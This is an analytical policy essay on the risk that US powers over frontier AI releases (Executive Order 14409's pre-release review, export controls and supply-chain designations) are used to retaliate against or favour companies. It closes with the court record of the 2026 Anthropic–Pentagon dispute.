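# The risk that government oversight of AI is used against companies in conflict with an administration

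## The powers at issue and what misuse would mean

Governments are acquiring powers to examine artificial intelligence (AI) models before release, delay them and label their makers security risks. An administration could use those powers against a company that has criticized it, sued it or refused its terms. Officials would cite safety or national security whether or not that was their motive, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were punishing the company.

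Few companies are exposed to this risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and Meta, Microsoft and others follow. A developer trains a model, tests it and sells access to it over the internet, so a hold on release stops the income the model would have earned. Until 2026 the US government had little say over when models were released. On returning to office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results. Some testing continued by agreement, and since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

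The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of such models. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration" (Vigliarolo, 2026, *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*).

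### What the government can do to an AI developer

Pre-release review, in which the government examines a model before its public release, is voluntary. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are worth reviewing, and the developer decides whether to take part. No statute backs the arrangement, so a company that declines breaks no law. This freedom to refuse is the company's main protection, but it is weaker if officials can use one of the other powers.

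Export controls are much more coercive. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these rules, which restrict giving technology to foreigners, including foreign nationals inside the United States. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular product now needs a license. Such a letter can take a model off the market, as in June 2026, when Anthropic responded to one by withdrawing two models from all its users.

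Under the U.S. Code, export-control decisions are exempt, with narrow exceptions, from the general provisions for public comment on new rules and for judicial review, a court's power to examine an official decision and set it aside. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department has gone beyond its own statute, and the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out how. Inside the United States, the controls apply to a "release" of technology to a foreigner. Commerce's export-control bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and a customer who types a question into a model never sees its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Commerce would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Anthropic itself says that foreign laboratories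 such as DeepSeek have done this to its models.

A third power, designation, works through government purchasing. A designation is a formal finding that puts a company or model in a legal category with consequences, such as exclusion from contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, and they define supply-chain risk differently.

Section 3252, titled *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* in the U.S. Code, allows the Secretary of Defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, to exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems on the ground that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. Until December 2024, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from the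 Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Congress replaced that requirement with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials". If the secretary also decides to keep the reasons secret, the company cannot challenge the exclusion through a bid protest, the usual way to contest a contract decision.

Section 4713 has a wider reach and requires more procedure. The head of any executive agency may use it, and the threat may come from "any person". It covers nearly all the information technology an agency buys, including cloud services. Two senior officials of the agency must first find a significant risk, and the company then gets notice and 30 days to answer. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first, but must give the notice and consider the answer as soon as practicable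 afterwards. Only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit can hear a challenge. Under a companion section of the U.S. Code, the government may show the judges classified evidence that the company never sees. Neither statute, by its terms, stops private customers from buying the company's products for their own use.

A president can also tell agencies to stop buying from a vendor, or to avoid a kind of product, without alleging sabotage. At the launch of his AI plan, Trump promised that the government would "deal only with AI that pursues truth, fairness, and strict impartiality". A Brookings commentary on that promise illustrates how broadly such a standard can be applied with the example of Missouri's attorney general, who wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta alleging bias because their models had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism.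 A procurement ban deprives a company of government revenue and perhaps harms its reputation. The law is fairly strict about formal debarment, which requires an agency to give the contractor notice and a chance to respond, but looser about an agency's preference for another supplier.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, gives the president powers to mobilize industry. Title I lets him require companies to accept and prioritize contracts necessary for national defense. Title III covers loans and grants, and Title VII lets the government gather information from industry. Biden relied on the act for his 2023 testing order. Ball and Frazier doubt that it could support compulsory vetting, since the power to gather information exists mainly to find weak points in the country's readiness for war, and forced disclosure of a model doesn't fit neatly under any of the titles. On their reading,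 a developer would have a good case against an order to submit a model for review. Its case against an order to prioritize a military contract would probably be weaker.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds no compulsory power to this list. It gave officials 60 days to set up the review described in section 3.

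The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, first develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's skill at cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director rules only on the threshold or also on each model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* takes it to mean each model. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

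While a model is still in development, its developer can ask whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Some press accounts wrongly said the 30 days came before the public release. Vigliarolo reported that a draft from May had allowed 90 days.

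Trusted partners are organizations that receive a covered model before the public does, and the developer and the government choose them together. Early access lets a bank or a power company use the model to find and fix security flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration relies heavily on this clause, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats it. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, credited the administration with rejecting formal licensing but feared "an unofficial system of AI governance".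 Others thought the order too weak. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that a workable mandatory regime would need just such a government benchmark, and regretted that the order went no further.

The disclaimer means only that section 3 creates no licensing requirement. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves whatever authority other agencies hold under other laws. Commerce could therefore impose an export license requirement on Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the text. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer could not sue under the order if a review ran past 30 days or if officials refused every partner it proposed.

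The order lacks several terms that would constrain officials. It does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the definition depends on a threshold set through a classified process. The order also gives no definition or criteria for "trusted partner". Just Security adds that it gives no purpose for the 30 days, no limit on how long the partners' early access may last and no date by which the model must be released to the public. On an ambitious reading, a developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to the partners indefinitely. The Brennan Center, in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), asks who has the final say if the testers have not finished by day 30, or if they and the developer disagree about the danger. On paper the developer may go ahead,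 but it would know that the government had other ways to act on its displeasure. Officials may have filled some of these gaps in the framework they finalized in August, but they had not published it by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### Discretion, selective enforcement and retaliation

Gaps like these give officials discretion, the freedom to decide cases without fixed criteria. Some discretion is unavoidable, because nobody can list in advance the dangerous abilities of future models, and a published test could help an attacker or let a developer train its model just to pass it. An official uses discretion legitimately when the decision serves the purpose of the power, rests on evidence about the product or its supplier, and would have been the same for another company that posed the same danger.

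Selective enforcement means applying a power to some parties and not to others in the same position. It does not require a grudge, since officials may spare a company whose owners are donors, pursue only the cases that reach the newspapers, or lack the staff to pursue every case. The administration has reduced CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, and an agency that short of staff will miss some cases.

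Retaliation is official action against a party because of what it said or whom it opposed, whatever reason the official gives. The test is what caused the action, so an official who blocks a model they would have approved if its maker had not sued the government has retaliated, even if no other company has a similar model to compare. If the cause is speech protected by the First Amendment, the action is unconstitutional even if the official could lawfully have done the same thing for a legitimate reason.

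Suppose a developer publicly opposes the administration's surveillance policy, and a month later officials send a letter asking it to delay a new model for three weeks because of its hacking ability. The letter could be identical in all of the following cases. The request is ordinary discretion if tests showed a serious danger and any developer would have received the same request. It is selective enforcement if a rival's model had the same test results but was released on schedule because its maker had friends in the White House. It is retaliation if officials had been ready to approve the model until they read the developer's statement, and it is both if they also let the favored rival release its model on schedule.

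Motives can also be mixed, since officials may dislike a company and still have found a real flaw in its product. Adam Conner of the progressive Center for American Progress is among the administration's harsher critics, but he concedes in the center's article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, says it is hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company drove the decision. Allies of the administration deny that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic played a part. The question is whether officials with the same evidence would have done this to a company they were on good terms with.

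### Signs that help to tell them apart

Outsiders can only infer the answer. Congress requires a court reviewing an exclusion under Section 4713 to set it aside if it is arbitrary, violates a constitutional right, exceeds the agency's authority, lacks substantial support in the record or departs from the procedures required by law. These grounds overlap with the signs of misuse that an outside observer would look for, but a decision can also fail on any of them through incompetence.

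The most direct sign of misuse is unequal treatment of comparable firms. If two models have similar abilities and the government delays only the one from a company that has criticized the administration, the danger they pose cannot explain the difference. This comparison is hard to make in AI because only three companies lead the field, and the first to reach a dangerous ability has no counterpart for a while. People outside government also cannot check whether two models scored alike on a classified benchmark.

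Timing is easier to observe and to misread. An action that comes days after a public quarrel looks suspicious, especially if officials had known of the supposed danger for months and done nothing. But officials may have first learned of it through the quarrel. For instance, a supplier negotiating a contract may reveal conditions that the buyer could in good faith regard as a risk.

Officials' own statements can also be evidence of misuse. If the official who made the decision said that the company deserved punishment for its politics, that is close to an admission. The same statement is weaker evidence if it comes from a colleague playing to an audience. The absence of such statements is very little evidence of proper use, because any careful official with a grudge would write only about security.

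Notice, consultation and risk assessment make officials look at the evidence before they act. If officials skip these steps when there is no emergency, it is reasonable to suspect that they had already decided on the result. This sign is more useful for some powers than for others. Section 4713 provides for a recommendation, a notice and a 30-day period for reply, and a court can check each of them. Section 3252 has had fewer such steps since the 2024 amendment. The June order has almost none that an outsider could check, so officials could misuse the review without visibly breaking a rule.

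A penalty broader than the stated danger also points toward some other purpose. Both supply-chain statutes require the official to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Fear that a model might fail in a weapons system, for example, is a poor reason to remove it from a payroll office. The Harvard Law Review essay notes a similar mismatch in the June export order, which covered all foreign nationals although Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries. But officials may also overreach in haste. An official with one day to respond to a report of a serious flaw may sensibly shut off more than turns out to be necessary, so it is worth watching whether the restriction narrows as evidence comes in.

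## The argument: how discretion over releases becomes leverage

Outsiders can look for these signs only once officials have done something. An official who controls when a model comes out may never have to do anything, because a company that expects a long hold has a reason to give way beforehand. Writers at libertarian, free-market and progressive institutions have made versions of this argument since early May 2026, when the press reported that the White House was considering a review of models before release. Their versions come down to four premises and a conclusion:

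1. Delay is costly to the developer of a frontier model.
2. The criteria for holding or clearing a model are vague or secret.
3. Courts review a hold slowly, or defer to the officials who imposed it.
4. A company that wins in court cannot recover what it lost while it waited.
5. An official can therefore extract concessions that no law requires, often by threat alone.

The premises show that discretion over releases gives officials an opportunity for leverage, but not that any official has used it. An honest official could hold that discretion for years without asking for anything improper.

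Proposals for government approval of AI models go back at least to 2023. Soon after Biden's testing order that year, an article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, compared AI with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites the same agency as a warning. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) writes that reviewing the safety of a new aircraft takes five to nine years, while AI developers often measure their cycles in months. The comparison supports only the premise about delay, because an aircraft maker, unlike a frontier developer in 2026, can read the standards it has to meet.

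### What each premise requires

A delay costs a developer little if customers wait for the new model, because most of the income is only postponed. The developer can keep selling the old model in the meantime, so it loses only what the new one would have added. The loss grows if customers go to a rival, or if the model is out of date by the time officials clear it. Both are plausible because new models come out often. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology policy group, pointed to six model releases in a recent three-month period.

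Some customers may also stay away after the hold is over. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects prudent buyers to split their work among several vendors and to hesitate before building the most capable American models into critical operations. A hold that a large firm could absorb might ruin a small one. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that startups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot survive delayed deployments, though large firms can.

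Vague criteria matter because they let an official change the outcome. If the NSA ran a secret test and cleared every model that scored below a fixed number, its director could not offer a company a pass in exchange for a favor. Secrecy adds to the leverage by hiding such trades. In a July 2026 post for the Cato Institute, Londoño wrote that nobody knew why the models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back were too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Maldonado makes a similar complaint about the talks that ended the June export controls on Anthropic, because the two sides settled through private letters and published no standard. Officials and the company presumably knew more than Londoño allows, but other developers did not and have to guess what the next review will demand.

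According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. The same report cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which organizations could have the newest models. Even if the denial is accurate, the lack of an approval process leaves a company with less to challenge, because officials never issue a refusal.

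A judge may suspend the hold long before the lawsuit ends. Judges can issue a preliminary injunction, which blocks an action while the case continues, within days or weeks. The premise is therefore true only if the hold ends before a judge acts or if judges are unwilling to second-guess the officials. Both are more likely when officials cite national security or rely on export controls, which are exempt from most of the general law on judicial review.

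Lawyers also disagree about how strong a company's case would be. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) called the legal authority for the June export order plausible, though he found the facts murky. Frazier (*Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, 2026) cited research that raises significant doubts about whether the export rules were meant to cover AI models at all. While this is unsettled, no developer can count on an early win. Londoño goes further and calls the informal review "essentially undisputable". That is too strong for the June letter, because a company could have challenged it in court, but it is about right for a request made by telephone.

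The premise about losses depends on the government's immunity from suits for money. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies, waives that immunity only for relief "other than money damages". The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits for money, but it excludes claims based on an official's use of discretion. A company could argue that a hold took its property without compensation, though courts seldom accept that argument when the restriction is temporary. If Congress promised to compensate companies for unlawful holds, the premise would be false, and a developer with a good case could afford to wait for a ruling.

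### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model that would earn $20 million a day more than the one it already sells. Officials can hold the release for 45 days. A lawsuit would take six months, and the company could not recover its losses even if it won. Refusing to cooperate would therefore cost the company $900 million (45 days at $20 million a day), whether or not the hold is lawful.

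An official lets the company know that the hold would end at once if it did one of the following:

- withdraw a public statement criticizing the administration, at a cost of $2 million in embarrassment and staff time;
- give up contract terms that forbid the use of its models for domestic surveillance, at a cost of $180 million as some customers and employees leave;
- drop an unrelated lawsuit against the government, which it values at $400 million;
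- retrain the model to favor the administration on political questions, at a cost of $1.5 billion in lost customers.

A company that cared only about money would agree to any of the first three, since each costs less than $900 million, and would refuse to retrain the model. Its choice changes if it has a quicker way out, or if the official has only made a threat.

| Situation | Expected cost of refusing | Demands the company would accept |
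|---|---|---|
| 45-day hold, no court relief in time | $900 million | Statement, contract terms, lawsuit |
| A court is certain to lift the hold on day 7 | $140 million | Statement |
| A court has an even chance of lifting the hold on day 7 | $520 million | Statement, contract terms, lawsuit |
| The law ends every hold on day 10 | $200 million | Statement, contract terms |
| No hold yet, but a one-in-four chance of a 45-day hold | $225 million | Statement, contract terms |

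Quick relief greatly reduces the official's leverage if the company can rely on it. With only an even chance of an injunction on day 7, the company accepts the same demands as before, so uncertainty about the law helps the official. The official loses nothing by making the threat in the last row, yet obtains a concession worth $180 million. A ten-day deadline is as effective as it appears in the table only if officials cannot follow the first hold with a second one under a different power.

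None of these protections would stop a company from withholding a public statement to avoid a hold on a release. The company gives up so little by withholding it that even the prospect of a one-day hold would be enough. If the argument is right, the most likely concessions are small ones that outsiders would hardly notice, such as a canceled speech or an executive declining to sign an open letter.

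The example leaves out several things that would weaken the official's position. If half the customers waited, the loss would fall to $450 million. An official who has to persuade three other agencies cannot promise much. The company may also expect further demands. Giving up $180 million at each of six releases would cost $1.08 billion, so a company that believed one fight would end the demands would do better to fight. And some companies will value refusing for reasons that have little to do with income.

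### Concessions that have little to do with safety

Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, made the argument about income and concessions in May 2026, before the June order. He wrote that under compulsory vetting, the government would be the only thing between a developer and its revenue. He expected the conditions to change over time. Officials might first ask for proof that a model will not help build a cyber weapon, and a later administration might ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X."

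He cites China as a precedent. The government there began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and he says regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. The case shows that a registration requirement can turn into a licensing requirement. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where a company can challenge a demand about content in an independent court.

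Cato's writers also worry most about speech. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026), a Cato analysis warned in May that a drug-style approval system for AI would give the executive branch a means of censorship and retaliation. By July, after officials had used export controls on Anthropic, Londoño thought an informal version of that system had arrived. He argued that the risk of retaliation is particularly high for a product that people use to create expressive content. He also predicted that companies declining the voluntary tests would face retaliation, but one episode is limited evidence for that prediction. In October, Londoño's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

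The fear of government control over AI content crosses party lines. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* says that conservatives and liberals alike "should recoil" at the thought of their opponents dictating what AI can say. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, finds it easy to imagine the Trump administration secretly imposing unconstitutional directives on content as a condition of release, citing officials' attempts to punish critics' speech and Trump's order against "woke AI". On the numbers above, a company would resist a demand to retrain its whole model, but a request that the model decline to discuss one scandal would cost it far less.

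Power over releases would also give the government more leverage in contract disputes. Castro observed in May that the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have looked very different if the government could easily hold up all of a company's commercial deployments. During that quarrel, the Pentagon could threaten only Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors. Officials who can hold up releases can also threaten a company's income from every private customer, even when the disputed terms concern only the military. A month after Castro wrote, the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market.

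Conner calls that action an implicit threat to every future frontier model. He notes that two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request, and he is certain that the company had noticed what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI could hardly have missed the news about its main rival, but the timing would also fit a company that agreed to a short delay because it shared the government's concern. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the main question for the industry is now how voluntary the review is.

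### Punishing enemies and rewarding friends

Officials can use the same discretion to favor a company, by clearing its model quickly or by choosing its allies as trusted partners. Favoritism is harder to challenge than punishment. A punished company knows it has lost something and may be able to sue for retaliation, but a favored company's rivals may never learn why their own reviews took longer. In a market with three leading developers, the two kinds of misuse also overlap, since a 45-day hold on one company gives the others time to win its customers.

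In Just Security, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath describes the second Trump administration as a "Chokepoint State". The idea comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who used "chokepoint effect" for the ability of some states to control others' access to crucial nodes in economic or information networks. Heath argues that the administration increasingly organizes its work around such nodes, and that whoever controls one can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules for everybody else. He compares the June order with the Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal funding in exchange for new obligations. The compact was formally voluntary, but Heath says officials backed it with threats over grants and visas.

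The text of the June order contains no such threat. Heath suggests that companies would join because the leading developers have staked billions of dollars on AI and want the government to protect their position. As long as they are confident of their access to the White House, they may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a comprehensive law. Early access for approved partners would keep smaller competitors out.

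As evidence, Heath cites a policy paper that OpenAI published on the day of the order, whose proposals imply a network of government-approved partners. He also cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which urged companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to be well placed for selection. The law firm's advice is the better evidence because it shows how a careful adviser read the incentives, whereas OpenAI's paper is also consistent with one of its executives' statement to Politico that no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. Heath acknowledges that the order may come to nothing.

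Conner illustrates favoritism with two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuses the Democratic National Committee, so that only one party has the newest models before an election. In the other, the president holds back a company's model while a competitor in which he or his family has invested releases its own. Conner doesn't allege that either has happened. The first case doesn't require a conflict with a developer, since the victim is a political party. It does require the developer's cooperation, because developers have a say in choosing partners, but a developer with a model awaiting release might decide not to object.

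Other writers expect favoritism even if no one plans it. Chilson has argued that arbitrary and informal decisions favor the well connected and can be worse than formal regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support a voluntary review, accept that letting officials help choose trusted partners gives them "a lever to pick winners and losers", and that organizations left out may be less prepared for new attacks. Castro expects laboratories to compete less on technical merit and more on their standing with regulators. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said in May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

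### Objections and replies

One reason to doubt the argument is that the government needs these companies, and so has reason not to cripple them. Liccardo (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Need a Regulator. It Needs a Referee*, pointed out that the NSA was installing Anthropic's model on its classified networks while the Pentagon was removing it from its own computers.

In an exchange Mowshowitz records, Jessica Tillipman argued that access to federal contracts gives the government great leverage over developers. Samuel Roland replied that Anthropic's refusal showed that the threat of exclusion was weak, and Tillipman answered that the other companies had accepted the government's terms. Both were talking about procurement, where officials who exclude a supplier lose its product. When officials hold up a public release, they can keep using the model while the public waits for it. The government's need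 for AI also protects the industry better than it protects any one company, particularly if agencies keep several suppliers, as a White House memo being prepared in May was to urge.

Retaliation may also be too politically damaging for an administration. The June order angered people well beyond Anthropic. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model when it was shut down, and that American investors and executives said the shutdown gave rivals time to catch up. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

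An official who makes a private threat avoids most of that political damage. Even the June order became public because Anthropic disclosed it, as Frazier noted, and a company that gives in has good reason to keep quiet. The government also doesn't get all the blame. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, held Anthropic's chief executive responsible for the export order because of his "ridiculous fear mongering" about AI. The risk of political damage is therefore a reasonable check on open, drastic action but a poor one on private requests.

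Courts are a more serious obstacle to misuse. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Their digital-rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported Anthropic in court and says a preliminary injunction stopped sanctions that would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Officials have less leverage over a company when they expect a court to block their sanctions.

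A court can help only a company that sues. A company that gives in to an official's hint has no government decision to challenge and would have to prove what the official meant. A developer with several models awaiting review may also hesitate to sue the people reviewing them. Litigation protects best against formal sanctions on a company already in open conflict with the government, which has the least left to lose by suing.

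The hardest objection to answer is that any power to stop a dangerous model requires discretion. Mowshowitz expects ad hoc control to become a tool of corruption, but thinks a formal power to block the most capable models will eventually be necessary and perhaps already is. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, concedes that voluntary schemes may need coercive tools. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. Conner accepts that Congress may have to let the president restrict a model temporarily. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks the June action may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, as he writes in *The Anthropic episode*.

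Officials would still have discretion without a formal review process. When Trump postponed an earlier draft of the order in May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials would keep seeking access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. They feared that a White House under pressure after an attack would then overreach. On this view, a formal review is safer than improvisation, even if it is open to some abuse. In *Locked Down*, Leicht likewise regards more state control as inevitable because the security risks are real, but he warns that trusting the state blindly could leave frontier AI to "capricious political appointees".

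The reply is that officials need discretion to judge the danger of an unfamiliar model, but not to keep their reasons from the company or to leave a rival's equally capable model alone. Frazier made the point about rivals the day after the June order, arguing that if the order was based on skill at cyber operations, other laboratories should have been getting letters too. The reply is less convincing about how long a hold can last. A short, fixed limit would remove much of the leverage in the worked example, but it could also allow the release of a model that officials still had good reason to fear.

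## What the court record shows about motive in the Anthropic case

Most of the argument about leverage is hypothetical, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is evidence of what some officials did, because the government had to file the papers behind its decision and defend them in court. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under Section 4713.

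### From clearance to ultimatum

U.S. intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, arranged to offer a government version of Claude to all three branches.

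The Pentagon's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model to do. Throughout this period, the Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concerns about the company.

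In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on a new Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. From December, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

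By January the disagreement was public. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, and Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The press reported on the talks, which annoyed both negotiators.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not contest. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and made no complaint about the security of its models. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon partners and other agencies, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production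 Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

These threats are hard to reconcile, because compelling a company to supply a product implies that the military cannot do without it, while excluding the company implies that the product is too dangerous to have. Lin later took the combination as a sign that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency, in a post on his social network, to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master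 class in arrogance and betrayal", directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk, and forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, Anthropic received the letter on March 4, and the company sued on March 9.

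### What Section 3252 lets a secretary do

Congress enacted what is now Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a global technology industry gave attackers a way into military systems. The law describes an adversary who sabotages a national security system, or plants a malicious function in it, to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon described these adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

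The secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is available, and must tell Congress which alternatives the department considered and why they were inadequate. Pentagon regulations also call for a joint recommendation by senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

A designation under this law is fairly narrow. It bars the supplier from systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, and from the components the Pentagon buys for those systems. It does not bind other federal agencies or let the secretary forbid contractors to deal with the supplier in unrelated business. Hegseth's post claimed far more power than the statute gives him. The government's lawyers conceded in court that he had no statutory basis for the ban on commercial activity, but he did not withdraw it.

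### The test for retaliation

Lin first blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* that Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The government then filed its administrative record, the documents on which an agency bases a decision. Both sides asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when no important fact is in genuine dispute.

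A company that alleges retaliation under the First Amendment has to prove three things:

1. It engaged in activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The official's action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the official's decision.

If the company succeeds, the burden shifts to the government, which must show that it would have taken the same action without the retaliatory motive. Showing that it could lawfully have done so is not enough.

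The government argued that negotiating a contract is not speech. Lin replied that Amodei had argued in public about how the military should use a powerful technology. The Supreme Court has held that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, and in NRA v. Vullo it rejected the idea that pressure on business relationships does not affect speech. The government did not dispute the second element. Contractors and AI researchers told the court that the measures had frightened them too.

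Lin judged motive by the timing of the measures and by what the officials had written. The measures came the day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. He and Trump both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took this as a complaint about public pressure, because the private emails had been courteous and Anthropic had offered to leave. Her reading is plausible, but the word can also be read as a complaint about the contract, since Trump was also angry that Anthropic wanted the military to obey "their Terms of Service".

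Michael's memo is stronger evidence because it contains the official reasons. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat". One of the reasons he listed for the increased risk was that Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael came close to admitting that Anthropic's speech was a factor when he cited its hostility in the press as a reason to penalize it.

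Lin found that Michael had attributed the escalation in risk "principally" to the publicity, which seems too strong. Michael put the contract terms first, and the press was one of several complaints. But Anthropic only had to show that speech was a substantial reason, not the main one.

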